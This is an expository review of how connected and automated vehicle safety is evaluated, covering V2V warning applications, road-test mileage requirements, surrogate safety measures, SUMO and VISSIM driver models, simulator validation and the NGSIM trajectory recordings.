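# Naturalistic driving data and simulation in evaluating the safety of connected and automated vehicles

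## What has to be shown before connected vehicles are deployed

A connected vehicle exchanges data by radio with other vehicles or with roadside equipment. An automated vehicle does part or all of its own driving. The term connected and automated vehicle covers vehicles that are either or both. The difference matters for testing because a vehicle that only receives radio warnings still has a human driver, while an automated vehicle may not. In vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication, vehicles send each other data directly by radio, mainly their position, speed and heading. Software in the receiving vehicle uses these data to warn the driver or change the vehicle's speed. Before a manufacturer releases such software, or a government requires it, someone has to show that it makes traffic safer. The evidence can come from driving on roads and test tracks, from recordings of ordinary traffic,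 or from simulation.

### What the algorithms do

V2V algorithms share one input, a short status message that each connected vehicle broadcasts up to ten times a second. It is called the Basic Safety Message in the United States and the Cooperative Awareness Message in Europe. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), a proposal by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, sets out the American version and would have required V2V radios in all new cars and light trucks. The message gives the sender's position, speed, heading and brake status, and it can add a predicted path, the steering angle or the turn signal. It does not include the owner's name or the vehicle identification number. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in November 2023. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2023) cites a newer V2V protocol and a Federal Communications Commission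 decision about the radio band. The 2017 proposal is still useful for its account of what the radios were supposed to achieve.

Intersection movement assist warns a driver approaching a crossroads about a car coming from the side that neither the driver nor the car's camera and radar can detect, for example because a building on the corner is in the way. Software in the driver's car uses messages from the other car to work out where it is, projects both paths a few seconds ahead, and alerts the driver if the two cars would reach the crossing point together. In the 2010 to 2013 crash data that NHTSA used, there were about 771,000 crashes of this type between light vehicles each year, and they killed 1,871 people annually.

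The emergency electronic brake light warns drivers when a car several vehicles ahead in a line of traffic brakes hard. The braking car broadcasts a message, and each car behind that receives it checks whether the braking car is relevant to its own path. If so, it warns its driver, whose view may be blocked by a truck. NHTSA left this application out of its benefit estimate, reasoning that such an advisory warning cannot be credited with avoiding a specific crash.

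Cooperative adaptive cruise control goes further, because here the software sets the speed. Ordinary adaptive cruise control measures the gap to the car in front by radar and can respond only once the gap or the closing speed has begun to change. The cooperative version also receives the leader's acceleration by radio, so it can start braking at almost the same moment and follow more closely. A simple form of the controller is:

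acceleration = k₁ × (gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (leader's speed − own speed) + k₃ × (leader's acceleration)

Only the last term needs the radio. Engineers want a line of such vehicles to have string stability, meaning that a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes back along the line. Without it, light braking at the front can grow into a full stop twenty cars back.

The range of a message determines how much time these applications have to respond. NHTSA proposed a minimum range of 300 metres in every direction, on slopes as well as on the flat, with a packet error rate under 10 percent. Many researchers instead use the packet delivery ratio, the share of sent messages that a receiver decodes, which would have to exceed 90 percent under the proposal. The agency acknowledged that the range is shorter in towns. This is a problem for intersection movement assist, which is most useful where a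 building stands between the two cars. An overall loss percentage also doesn't show whether losses are clustered. If each message had an independent 10 percent chance of failing, a receiver would miss a given run of three only once in a thousand times, but a wall can block every message until the cars are nearly in sight of each other.

Both vehicles also need the equipment. The penetration rate is the share of vehicles on the road that have it. If equipped vehicles mix evenly with the rest, both vehicles are equipped in only 1 percent of two-vehicle meetings at a penetration rate of 10 percent, and in 25 percent at a rate of 50 percent. NHTSA therefore expected the early benefits to be quite low. It estimated that intersection movement assist and a similar warning for left turns could together prevent 424,901 to 594,569 crashes and save 955 to 1,321 lives a year if every vehicle had them.

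### Why road testing alone cannot settle safety

The obvious way to check such an estimate is to put the vehicles on the road and count deaths. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive. Suppose that the true rate is F deaths per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no death, and who wants 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below F, needs enough miles to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

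(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and, when F is small, ln(1 − F) is very close to −F.

The latest American rate, from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is an estimated 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for January to June 2026. Three divided by that rate is about 294 million miles. The half-year rate may be slightly lower than the full-year rate will be. In 2025 the rate was 1.05 for the first half and, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, 1.10 for the whole year. Using 1.10 makes little difference, since it lowers the requirement only to 273 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used an older rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles,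 which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years if they drove day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. At the 2026 rate the same fleet would need more than 13 years, because the test gets longer as ordinary driving gets safer.

This is the best case, in which nobody dies. If deaths do occur, estimating their rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 of them, which Kalra and Paddock calculate would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Less severe outcomes take less driving to test. Kalra and Paddock counted 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the test distances are then only about 4 million miles without an injury and 1.6 million miles without a crash. Road testing can therefore provide some evidence about minor crashes, at least for a vehicle that has none.

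Kalra and Paddock considered fully self-driving vehicles. Testing V2V warnings would take even more miles, because their expected effect on deaths is small. NHTSA estimates that they would save 955 to 1,321 lives a year, which is 3 to 4 percent of the 33,020 annual deaths in its crash data. If the warnings cut the death rate by 4 percent from 1.02 per 100 million miles, the drop would be expected to reach significance only after roughly 160 billion miles, under a one-sided test at the 5 percent level that takes the present rate as known exactly. All those miles would have to be driven in traffic where every car has the radio, which a trial cannot arrange. At a penetration rate of 10 percent, only one in ten of the cars that an equipped car meets is also equipped, so it has to drive ten times as far to collect the same experience. The Safety Pilot, a trial of about 2,800 connected vehicles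 in Ann Arbor, Michigan, logged 34 million miles, around a ninth of what the rule of three requires for the simpler question.

Road testing has problems besides mileage. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a mapping of 235 studies, points out that a software change can require new evidence, and that road tests expose other people to the failures the tests are meant to find. *Data-driven Traffic Simulation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes the drawbacks of the alternatives for automated vehicles. A test track gives control over the conditions but cannot reproduce the unpredictability of other drivers. A driving simulator, in which a person sits at a mock-up of a car, is expensive to scale up, and people may drive differently when they know someone is watching.

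### Counting close calls

Crashes are too rare to count, so researchers count close calls, which are far more common. They use surrogate safety measures, which are quantities that stand in for crashes. The best known is time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speed and course. For two vehicles on the same line, it is the gap between them divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.

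NHTSA's reasoning about radio range contains an example. One car pulls out to overtake on a two-lane road while another comes the other way, 300 metres off, each at 60 miles an hour, or 26.8 metres a second:

time to collision = 300 / (26.8 + 26.8) = 5.6 seconds

The agency presented these 5.6 seconds as the time available to detect the danger and issue a warning. That overstates the time, because the driver also has to react and return to the proper lane within it.

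To evaluate an algorithm, an analyst can choose a threshold, for instance 1.5 seconds, and count how often time to collision falls below it with the algorithm on and off. Such counts accumulate quickly, but time to collision misses some dangerous situations. A car that follows five metres behind another at exactly the same speed has an infinite time to collision, even though it could crash if the car ahead braked. Two cars that cross a junction half a second apart have no time to collision, because they would miss each other on their present courses. For crossings, analysts therefore often use post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving the conflict area and the other entering it. With either measure, analysts need to check that close calls and crashes rise and fall together in the traffic being studied, because otherwise a fall in close calls is not evidence of fewer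 crashes.

### The charge that simulation lacks "network realism"

Evaluating safety requires close calls, and the cheapest way to produce them is in a microscopic traffic simulator, software such as SUMO or VISSIM that moves each vehicle individually according to rules. The driver model is the rule that sets a simulated vehicle's speed and lane based on what is around it. Researchers calibrate a simulator by adjusting its parameters until chosen outputs, such as traffic flow or average speed, match measurements.

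The other source is naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of people driving as they normally would, without instructions. These usually consist of trajectories, which give each vehicle's position over time, typically sampled 10 to 30 times a second. An analyst can replay them by moving the surrounding vehicles exactly as recorded. This reproduces the behavior of real drivers, but the surrounding vehicles cannot react to the tested vehicle. In a closed-loop test, the tested vehicle and the surrounding vehicles react to each other. Simulators make this possible by using artificial drivers.

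In *Extraction of V2V Encountering Scenarios from Naturalistic Driving Database*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2018) reduced the problem of evaluating connected vehicles to choosing a driving model and a network configuration. They argued that researchers had worked on the first and neglected the second. Studies in VISSIM and SUMO relied on established driver models, which Mo and colleagues accepted as reproducing a vehicle's driving "precisely enough". But they wrote that simulation with such single-vehicle models lacked "network realism", which limited its use to a single site, such as one intersection. They proposed taking real encounters from the GPS logs of connected vehicles instead.

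The paper does not define network realism, and its criticism rests on argument because it has no experiment comparing simulated encounters with recorded ones. Its use of the term also shifts. Mo and colleagues credit NGSIM, a set of camera recordings from several American road corridors, with network realism, then fault it in the next sentence for its limited scope. The term therefore cannot simply mean covering a whole road network, since a few filmed corridors can qualify. A workable reading is how closely a test reproduces where, when and in what arrangement vehicles meet across a network. But a critic who calls a simulation unrealistic could mean any of three defects.

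One is how individual drivers behave, including how much room they leave, how late they brake and how much they differ from one another. The concession by Mo and colleagues looks too generous here. Chen and colleagues object that hand-written simulated drivers tend to be unrealistic and rarely vary enough, and that the intelligent driver model, a widely used car-following rule, always responds the same way to the same situation. This is a serious problem for evaluating an emergency-brake warning, because the benefit depends on inattentive drivers who would otherwise have braked late, and a model in which every driver is attentive does not include them.

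Another defect is that a model fitted to drivers one at a time can match each driver's speeds and gaps but still get the interactions between drivers wrong. For example, a driver waiting to turn left edges forward, an oncoming driver slows down, and the first driver turns. These actions make sense only in relation to each other. Chen and colleagues make the related criticism that many statistical models of driving treat vehicles as independent of each other.

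The term "network configuration" best fits the remaining defect, which concerns where and when vehicles meet. In a simulator the analyst supplies the roads, signals and trips, and this determines, often without the analyst meaning it to, how many cars cross paths at a blind corner. To take invented numbers, a junction warning might come in time in 99 percent of conflicts at open crossroads and in 90 percent at walled ones. If nine out of ten conflicts in the simulated town happen at open crossroads, the miss rate is 1.9 percent. If the real town splits them evenly, its miss rate is 5.5 percent, nearly three times as high, even though every simulated driver behaved realistically. Radio performance also depends on how traffic is arranged. NHTSA considered an extreme case, a major interchange with overpasses, where about 800 equipped vehicles could be transmitting within range of a single one.

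Researchers also have to choose how to define an encounter, the period in which two vehicles are close enough to affect each other. Mo and colleagues set the limit at 100 metres, which is reasonable for two cars in a queue. But two cars approaching head-on, each at 60 miles an hour, close that distance in 1.9 seconds, so most of the time in which a warning could have helped has passed before the encounter begins.

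### False confidence and false alarms

All three defects contribute to the realism gap, the difference between what happens in a simulation and what happens in the corresponding real traffic. Lambertenghi and colleagues, who call it the reality gap and write about automated driving, separate two ways in which it can spoil a test. If the simulator is more benign than reality, failures that would occur on the road never appear, and the result is false confidence. If the simulation produces failures that do not recur in reality, the result is a false alarm, and engineers spend their time on a fault of the simulator. (A false alarm in this sense is a wrong test result. It is not the same as a needless warning to a driver, which is a fault in the product.)

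A simulation of intersection movement assist that omits buildings, so that every message arrives, can give developers false confidence. A simulation in which no driver gives way out of courtesy will tend to produce many conflicts that real drivers would have resolved, and may lead a developer to reject a sound design. Such a false alarm mostly wastes the developer's time, although people also die when a useful warning never reaches the market. False confidence endangers road users because the undetected failure reaches the road. With about one death per hundred million miles, the failure could take years of driving to show up in the fatality figures.

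A simulator can have the wrong average speed on a side street and still correctly evaluate a brake warning for the motorway. Conversely, Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that narrowing a discrepancy or adding real-world content does not by itself establish that simulated and physical tests would lead to the same conclusion. Recorded encounters could therefore answer the 2018 complaint about where vehicles meet but leave the effect of a new warning unknown, because a log of positions cannot show how the same drivers would have responded to it.

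## Simulation built on driver models: SUMO and VISSIM

Mo and colleagues accepted the driver models in SUMO and VISSIM but objected to the network around them. Their objection is easier to judge if we know which parts of a simulated encounter the software computes and which the analyst supplies. SUMO is an open-source simulator from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), and VISSIM is a commercial one from the German company PTV Group.

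### One step of a simulation

Before a run, the analyst gives the simulator a road network, the travel demand and a set of routes. The network is a map of lanes, junctions, speed limits and signal timings. The demand lists each trip's origin, destination and departure time. The routes specify the roads each trip uses, and the analyst can enter them by hand or let the software choose fast ones.

The software then advances the traffic in short steps, which last one second by default in SUMO. In each step, a car-following rule sets every vehicle's speed based on the vehicle ahead. A lane-change rule moves a vehicle over if its route requires it or if the next lane is faster. At junctions, a right-of-way rule holds a vehicle back until its signal is green or the priority traffic leaves a large enough gap. The simulator then updates all the positions. *SUMO's Interpretation of the Krauß Model*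 (Erdmann and Wagner, 2025) reports that updating speeds takes only about a third of SUMO's computing time, while junctions and lane changes take the rest.

A single setting can remove the events that a study is about. According to SUMO's documentation, an analyst can run a network without lanes inside the junctions. Vehicles still obey right of way, but they jump instantly from the stop line to the far side, so they cannot collide inside the junction or wait there to turn left. A test of intersection movement assist on such a network would have no crossing paths to warn about. Even with those lanes present, SUMO's model of a driver who has to give way normally has access to the arrival times of cars on the priority road, whether or not a building blocks the view, so a warning would add no information.

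### SUMO's safe speed

SUMO's default car-following rule comes from Stefan Krauß, who developed it in the 1990s. Each driver picks the highest speed that would still allow a stop behind the car ahead. Suppose the leader is travelling at v_lead and brakes to a halt at a rate b, which takes v_lead²/2b metres. The follower, travelling at v, first covers vτ metres during a reaction time τ and then needs v²/2b metres to stop. If the gap between them is g, the follower stops in time when

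v²/2b + vτ ≤ v_lead²/2b + g

The largest speed that satisfies this is

v_safe = −bτ + √(b²τ² + v_lead² + 2bg)

Take a braking rate of 4.5 m/s², a reaction time of 1 second, a leader at 15 m/s and a gap of 20 metres:

v_safe = −4.5 + √(20.25 + 225 + 180) = 16.1 m/s

The follower may drive slightly faster than the leader because the gap is longer than the 15 metres that a car at the leader's speed would cover in the reaction time. The simulator then compares this speed with the driver's maximum and with the speed that the car can reach in one step, takes the lowest, and subtracts a random amount:

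new speed = min(v + aΔt, v_safe, v_max) − εξaΔt

Here a is the maximum acceleration, Δt is the length of the step, ξ is a random number between 0 and 1, and ε, also between 0 and 1, sets how imperfect the driver is. With a = 2.6 m/s² and ε = 0.5, a follower travelling at 15 m/s ends a one-second step at between 14.8 and 16.1 m/s. Because the random term can only slow the car, an imperfect driver in this model dawdles but never follows too closely by mistake.

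SUMO no longer uses the square-root formula by default. The formula assumes smooth braking, whereas a simulated car changes speed in jumps, and Erdmann and Wagner report that this mismatch could cause collisions. For instance, a car at 4 m/s can stop within a single one-second step without moving forward, although the formula gives a braking distance of almost two metres. SUMO now adds up the braking distance step by step. In the example above, this gives 16.25 m/s, so the older formula remains a good guide to how the simulated drivers behave.

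Rearranging the inequality also shows that when a follower picks a speed above the leader's, the time to collision at that moment is at least τ + (v + v_lead)/2b. For two cars whose speeds average 15 m/s, that is 1 + 3.3 = 4.3 seconds. An analyst who counts times to collision below 1.5 seconds will therefore find none in ordinary following at that speed, unless the leader then brakes hard or another car cuts in.

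### VISSIM's perception thresholds

VISSIM uses a model based on what a driver can perceive, which Rainer Wiedemann published in 1974. PTV Group's *Driving states in the traffic flow model according to Wiedemann* distinguishes four states. A driver who comes up behind a slow truck on an empty road passes through three of them. At first the truck is too far away to matter, and the driver holds a preferred speed (free driving). When the driver is close enough to notice the difference in speed, they slow to match the truck (approaching). They then keep a roughly constant distance (following). The fourth state, braking, begins if the gap falls below the driver's desired safety distance, for example because another car cuts in.

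The thresholds between the states depend on both distance and speed difference. Drivers notice a small difference only at short range but react to a large one from far away. PTV Group's *Operating principles of the car following model* explains that drivers cannot judge the speed of the vehicle ahead exactly, so the driver behind the truck slows a little too much. The gap grows until the driver notices and gently accelerates, and the cycle repeats. The thresholds and preferred distances also vary from one simulated driver to the next.

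VISSIM offers two versions of the model, Wiedemann 74 and Wiedemann 99. In the second, PTV Group's *Defining the Wiedemann 99 model parameters* gives the desired safety distance as

safety distance = CC0 + CC1 × speed

where CC0 is the distance between stationary cars and CC1 is a time gap. With 1.5 metres and 0.9 seconds, a driver at 15 m/s wants 15 metres. A further parameter, CC2, lets the gap drift upward by 4 metres by default before the driver closes it, so the actual distance swings between 15 and 19 metres. In the older version the distance grows with the square root of speed. PTV Group's *Editing the driving behavior parameter car following model* recommends that version for weaving traffic at low speeds, where it gives the larger distances.

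This is a richer account of a driver than Krauß's, but it complicates V2V studies. By default, a VISSIM driver takes into account four vehicles ahead. Unless the analyst changes this setting, a simulated driver without the emergency electronic brake light may already be reacting to the hidden braking car, in which case the simulation will understate the warning's benefit.

### What a simulated crash means

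Krauß proved that cars obeying an approximate version of his rule never hit each other, provided they start at safe speeds. It later became clear that the reaction time must also be at least as long as the simulation step, and that the follower's brakes must be no stronger than the leader's. For example, if the leader brakes at 3 m/s² and the follower at 6 m/s², the follower can plan to stop behind the leader's final position and still hit the leader on the way there. SUMO prevents this by having the follower assume that the leader brakes as hard as the follower can.

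SUMO produces rear-end crashes only if an analyst adds their causes. Erdmann and Wagner call the absence of crashes a "show-stopper" for modelling safety. The causes they list are a reaction time shorter than the simulation time step, random errors in the perceived gap and leader speed, and a setting that makes followers underestimate how hard the leader can brake. SUMO's documentation adds an option that makes a driver ignore chosen vehicles. Erdmann and Wagner say that building a proper safety model on these options takes considerable work, because researchers can observe how a driver reacts but not the perception behind the reaction. If a study switches on such errors and finds that a warning prevents 40 percent of crashes, that figure depends partly on the error rate the researchers chose.

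Unintended crashes also occur, mostly at junctions and during lane changes. In 2017 a SUMO user told the project's mailing list that a simple four-armed junction with 750 vehicles an hour had produced eight collisions an hour. A real junction with that rate would have about 70,000 a year. Jakob, the developer who replied, explained that tight junction geometry can trigger the optional check for collisions inside junctions even when the driving logic works as intended. Collisions that appear with this check turned off point to unsafe signals, unsafe parameters or a bug.

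The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) met the same problem when it developed the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM), software that counts close calls in simulated traffic. FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) lists the simulated crashes that the researchers removed before counting close calls. A motorway interchange with medium traffic in VISSIM had 44 crashes per simulated hour in which one vehicle drove through another. An intersection with heavy traffic in a simulator called TEXAS had 649 per hour. In most scenarios, the researchers could not eliminate such crashes without changing the driver parameters or the road layout beyond reasonable limits. The crashes occur because the rules for lane changes and junctions let vehicles into positions that the car-following rule cannot handle, so they are poor evidence about real crashes.

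### Do simulated conflicts predict real crashes?

SSAM counts conflicts instead of relying on crashes. A conflict is a situation in which two vehicles will probably collide unless one of them takes evasive action. The analyst simulates an intersection several times and exports every vehicle's position at intervals of about a tenth of a second. SSAM projects the vehicles forward along their paths and records a conflict when two of them would overlap within a chosen time, such as 1.5 seconds. It also records measures of each conflict's severity, including the smallest time to collision and the speeds involved.

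FHWA's main test compared these counts with insurance claims at 83 urban intersections with traffic signals in British Columbia, modelled in VISSIM. *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* reports that intersections with more simulated conflicts tended to have more crashes. The rank correlation between conflicts and crashes was 0.463, and conflicts accounted for 41 percent of the variation in crashes (R² = 0.41). But a formula using only each intersection's average daily traffic accounted for 68 percent. Since traffic volume is also an input to the simulation, conflict counts could correlate with crashes simply because busy intersections have more of both. The simulations covered only the morning peak, which put SSAM at some disadvantage.

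Conflicts between crossing vehicles, which intersection movement assist is supposed to prevent, were the exception. They did not correlate significantly with crashes, and the simulation produced too few of them. The simulation also produced about 20,000 conflicts for each real crash, and this ratio varied by type of conflict. A device that removes a tenth of all conflicts will therefore not necessarily remove a tenth of crashes, since it may mainly remove a type that rarely leads to a crash.

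A V2V evaluation has to estimate how safety changes at one place when something about the traffic changes, not just rank intersections. FHWA's closest test of this compared 11 pairs of road designs, with mixed results. In one pair, the researchers expected a double roundabout to be safer than a conventional diamond interchange, but which design appeared safer depended on the traffic volume and on the time-to-collision threshold used to count conflicts. The roundabout had fewer conflicts per hour in low traffic (22 against 53) but more in heavy traffic (773 against 251). Even in low traffic, it had slightly more of the most severe conflicts, those with a time to collision of half a second or less.

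The choice of software also affects the counts. When FHWA modelled the same five intersections in four simulators, VISSIM always gave the fewest conflicts. *Validation of the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model for Assessment of Intersection Safety*, by Vasconcelos, Neto and colleagues, suggests that such problems arise because developers built these simulators to study traffic flow and left out parts that safety analysis needs.

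Abdelhalim and Abbas (2022), in *An Assessment of Safety-Based Driver Behavior Modeling in Microscopic Simulation*, measured how much the driver model alone can change the result. They filmed an urban intersection for an hour, built it in VISSIM, and ran it once with the default Wiedemann model and once with a car-following model fitted to the filmed vehicles. Of 2,667 simulated vehicles, 31 had a time to collision of one second or less at some point under the default model, against 210 under the fitted one. The roads, signals and traffic volumes were the same in both runs, so the difference came from the driver model. The paper does not report how many such moments the camera recorded, so the fitted model's count is not necessarily right.

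### Calibration

FHWA's *Chapter 3. Data Assessment* describes the usual order of steps for calibrating a simulator. The analyst first adjusts the parameters that determine how much traffic a road can carry, such as following distances, reaction times and the gaps that drivers accept when turning left, until queues at bottlenecks discharge at the measured rate. The analyst next makes local adjustments, such as for parked cars or narrow shoulders, and then adjusts route choice until the volume on each road is about right. Finally, the analyst makes small changes to speeds and capacities until travel times agree with measurements.

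All these targets are averages, typically over 15 minutes, and many combinations of parameters can match an average. *A Framework for Validating Traffic Simulation Models at the Vehicle Trajectory Level* (Xyntarakis, Alexiadis and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a road on which simulated journeys take too long. The analyst can raise the drivers' preferred speed, make them overtake more aggressively or reduce the number of cars. Each change may correct the travel time, but they affect safety differently.

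Modellers also commonly leave some of the parameters that matter most for collision warnings at their defaults. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Driving Behavior* recommends changing only three of VISSIM's car-following parameters: the standstill distance, the time gap and the size of the drift in following distance. This leaves the parameter for when a driver starts to brake for a slower vehicle at its default, which is sensible for a study of congestion but less so for a study of collision warnings.

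Safety calibration at one site transfers only partly to another. Abdelhalim and Abbas cite work by Essa and Sayed, who tuned VISSIM at one intersection to match simulated conflicts to observed ones as closely as possible, then tested the settings at a nearby intersection. The tuned settings still did better than the defaults, but not all of them transferred. Simulating a whole city requires such transfers because not every intersection is filmed.

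### Checking the motion second by second

The framework that Xyntarakis and colleagues wrote for FHWA supplies the checks that 15-minute averages leave out. Its safety measures include time to collision, crashes and near-crashes per mile, and the risk that a lane change creates for the driver who makes it and the driver behind. Other measures cover what cars and passengers can physically tolerate, such as the range of acceleration and how abruptly it changes. The rest describe traffic flow, including how often vehicles change lanes and how average speed falls as the road fills up. An analyst calculates each measure for simulated and recorded vehicles and compares the distributions.

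The same team tested the framework in *Proof of Concept for the Trajectory-Level Validation Framework for Traffic Simulation Models* (2017). They compared a simulation of a stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, calibrated to average speeds and volumes, with half an hour of NGSIM recordings of the same road. For hard braking, they used data from an instrumented car that research assistants drove in the area in 2016.

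| Measure | Simulation | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Mean vehicle speed | 14.1 mph | 15.2 mph |
| Median vehicle speed | about 8 mph | about 12 mph |
| Average speed at 50 vehicles per mile | about 11 mph | about 21 mph |
| Lane changes in half an hour | 8,114 | 1,872 |
| Braking harder than 1 g, per vehicle mile | about 2.2 | none |

Most simulated vehicles crawled, but about a tenth travelled at close to 40 mph and raised the mean speed enough that the simulation would have passed as calibrated on that measure. Simulated drivers changed lanes more than four times as often as real ones. About twice per mile, they also braked harder than 1 g, roughly the limit for a modern car on a dry road. In 136 cases the braking exceeded 2 g, which no ordinary car can achieve.

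This braking makes the count of near-crashes unreliable. The team found 2,585 near-crashes, defined as braking above 1 g, or braking above 0.5 g with a time to collision under 2 seconds. Since there were 2,583 cases of braking above 1 g, nearly all the near-crashes seem to have been implausible braking. They occurred more than twice per vehicle mile, whereas a naturalistic driving study elsewhere found 214 per million miles, roughly a ten-thousandth of that rate. The trial's own table gives simulated rates about 15 times higher than two per mile, which is inconsistent with its stated rate of about one near-crash every half mile. The simulator may have used extreme braking to avoid collisions, as early versions of SUMO did, but Xyntarakis and colleagues did not establish the cause.

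The trial also exposed a problem with applying safety measures to recordings. In the raw NGSIM data, small errors in position produced so many false collisions that the team averaged the data over one-second intervals. Even then, of the time when time to collision was under 14 seconds, 1.3 percent was spent below one second, compared with 0.1 percent in the simulation. The share was also about 0.1 percent in recordings of an earlier period, from which a team member had removed measurement noise. Measurement error therefore probably caused the excess of dangerous moments in the real traffic data. The classification of lane changes by risk was less sensitive to the noise.

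The trial is weak evidence against simulators in general. Xyntarakis and colleagues did not name the software, and they warned against treating the results as typical of any simulator or of a well-calibrated model. An input error put vehicles meant for the carpool lane into the lane beside it. They moved into the carpool lane about 400 feet into the section, where lane changing peaked, so the error probably accounts for part of the excess. The trial does show that a model can match the average speed on a road while its vehicles move in ways that would invalidate a test of a brake warning. The team recommended against simulating connected vehicles until someone has checked the second-by-second motion of the model's vehicles.

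Analysts can also use trajectories to set the parameters in the first place. In a 2021 study, FHWA added trajectories to the calibration and had its most impressive results on Interstate 75, the only site it filmed from a helicopter instead of drones, where the recordings followed vehicles for 1.2 miles. This approach can correct how simulated drivers behave on the filmed road, but it cannot determine where vehicles meet in the rest of the network.

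### Does simulation lack network realism?

SUMO and VISSIM can both run thousands of vehicles that react to one another, and researchers have published SUMO scenarios of Luxembourg City, Monaco and the Bavarian city of Ingolstadt. The Luxembourg scenario covers 24 hours of traffic, and its developers presented it in 2015 for research on vehicle networks. Three years later, Mo and colleagues complained that simulation is confined to a single site, which is wrong if they meant its scale.

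The complaint has more force against the demand and the routes, which together determine which vehicles meet. Analysts rarely know every trip in a city. They typically estimate trips from statistics on where people live and work, assign them to quick routes, and adjust the result to match traffic counts. But very different encounters can produce the same counts. Suppose detectors at a crossroads count 500 vehicles an hour entering and 500 leaving on each of the four arms. These counts fit both a simulation in which every driver goes straight on and one in which every driver turns right. In the first, the streams of traffic cross, while in the second (where people drive on the right) they never do. A junction warning system would have many potential conflicts to warn about in the first simulation and almost none in the second.

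Turning counts would resolve the ambiguity at that junction, but the problem is larger across a city. Dividing a city into 100 zones gives 9,900 possible pairs of origin and destination, and a few hundred detectors cannot determine the traffic between all of them. Assumptions about which vehicles have radios add to the uncertainty. Analysts often give radios to a random share of the simulated vehicles, but owners of new cars may live in the same districts and commute at the same hours. Equipped cars would then meet each other more often than the penetration rate implies.

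How much this matters depends on the application. Cooperative adaptive cruise control on a motorway mainly involves vehicles in one lane, so realistic braking and radio losses are far more important to a test of string stability than accurate trips across town. For intersection movement assist, the mix of junctions and crossing movements largely determines the result.

The complaint therefore holds for city simulations whose demand and routes rest on assumptions or on a loose fit to traffic counts. But there is more direct evidence against the driver models, which Mo and colleagues accepted. Changing the driver model produced seven times as many dangerous moments at one intersection, and vehicles in the Interstate 80 simulation braked in ways that no real car could. The case against simulated networks still rests mainly on argument. An analyst could test it by finding every pair of vehicles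 that come within 100 metres of each other, in a simulated city and in logs from connected vehicles in the same city, and comparing how often they meet, at what angles and at what closing speeds. FHWA's *Emerging Data Cleaning and Fusion for Traffic Model Calibration* (2024) includes connected-vehicle data among the new sources for calibrating simulators.

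## The NGSIM recordings: contents, uses and measured errors

Xyntarakis and colleagues checked their simulation of Interstate 80 against recordings from the Next Generation Simulation programme, or NGSIM. FHWA ran the programme in the 2000s to give developers of traffic simulators real driving data for fitting their models, and released the data for free. Researchers soon used the recordings for other purposes, including tests of V2V and automated driving. But some of the recorded positions are wrong by several metres, and almost two decades passed before anyone traced some of the main causes.

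### Four stretches of road

NGSIM researchers filmed two motorways and two city streets.

| Site | Date | Road in view | Recording time | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate 80, Emeryville, California | 13 April 2005 | about 500 m, six lanes in one direction | 45 minutes, afternoon | 5,648 |
| US Highway 101, Los Angeles | 15 June 2005 | about 640 m, five lanes in one direction | 45 minutes, morning | 6,101 |
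| Lankershim Boulevard, Los Angeles | 16 June 2005 | about 500 m, both directions, three junctions | 30 minutes, morning | 2,442 |
| Peachtree Street, Atlanta | 8 November 2006 | about 640 m, both directions, five junctions | 30 minutes, midday and afternoon | a few thousand |

The Federal Highway Administration describes the three Californian sites in its fact sheets *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006), *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007) and *Lankershim Boulevard Dataset* (2007). For the Atlanta site, *Learning Phase Competition for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) gives the recording date and the number of cameras, which was eight, and *Sparse Travel Time Estimation from Streaming Data* (2018) gives the length of road and the two 15-minute recording periods. Together, the recordings from the four sites cover two and a half hours of traffic and 2.3 kilometres of road.

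Researchers have studied the errors in the Interstate 80 data more closely than those from any other NGSIM site. Seven synchronised cameras on the roof of a 30-storey building beside the motorway each filmed a different section of the eastbound side. They recorded from 4:00 to 4:15, from 5:00 to 5:15 and from 5:15 to 5:30 in the afternoon, as congestion built up and then filled the road. Software called NG-VIDEO tracked the vehicles through the video. The data list each vehicle's position along and across the road, speed, acceleration and lane ten times a second. They also give its length and type and identify the vehicles ahead and behind.

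Coifman and Li (2024), in *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras*, explain how the NGSIM researchers converted camera images into vehicle positions. Most of the cameras filmed the road at an angle, so the researchers first projected each image onto a flat map of the road using a homography, a standard transformation that keeps straight lines straight. They then cropped the seven projected images so that each began exactly where the previous one ended. This gave continuous trajectories over just under 1,600 feet, provided that the projection and cropping were accurate.

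### Three tests of connected and automated driving

A V2V system receives nothing from vehicles without a radio, and in the early years of deployment that is most of them. Goodall, Smith and Park (2014), in *Microscopic Estimation of Freeway Vehicle Positions from the Behavior of Connected Vehicles*, tried to infer where the unequipped vehicles are from how the connected ones drive. If a connected car accelerates much less than its driver would on a clear road, another car is probably in the way. Their algorithm uses Wiedemann's car-following model, the one in VISSIM, to predict each connected car's acceleration. When the actual acceleration falls short by more than 0.2 g, or 1.96 m/s², the algorithm adds an unseen car in front. It estimates that car's speed as

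leader's speed = own speed + 0.162 × own acceleration

and works out the distance from the model. A connected car that is travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² therefore gets a leader travelling at 9.7 m/s. The added car then moves according to the same model until a connected car overlaps its position and no longer reacts to it, at which point the algorithm deletes it.

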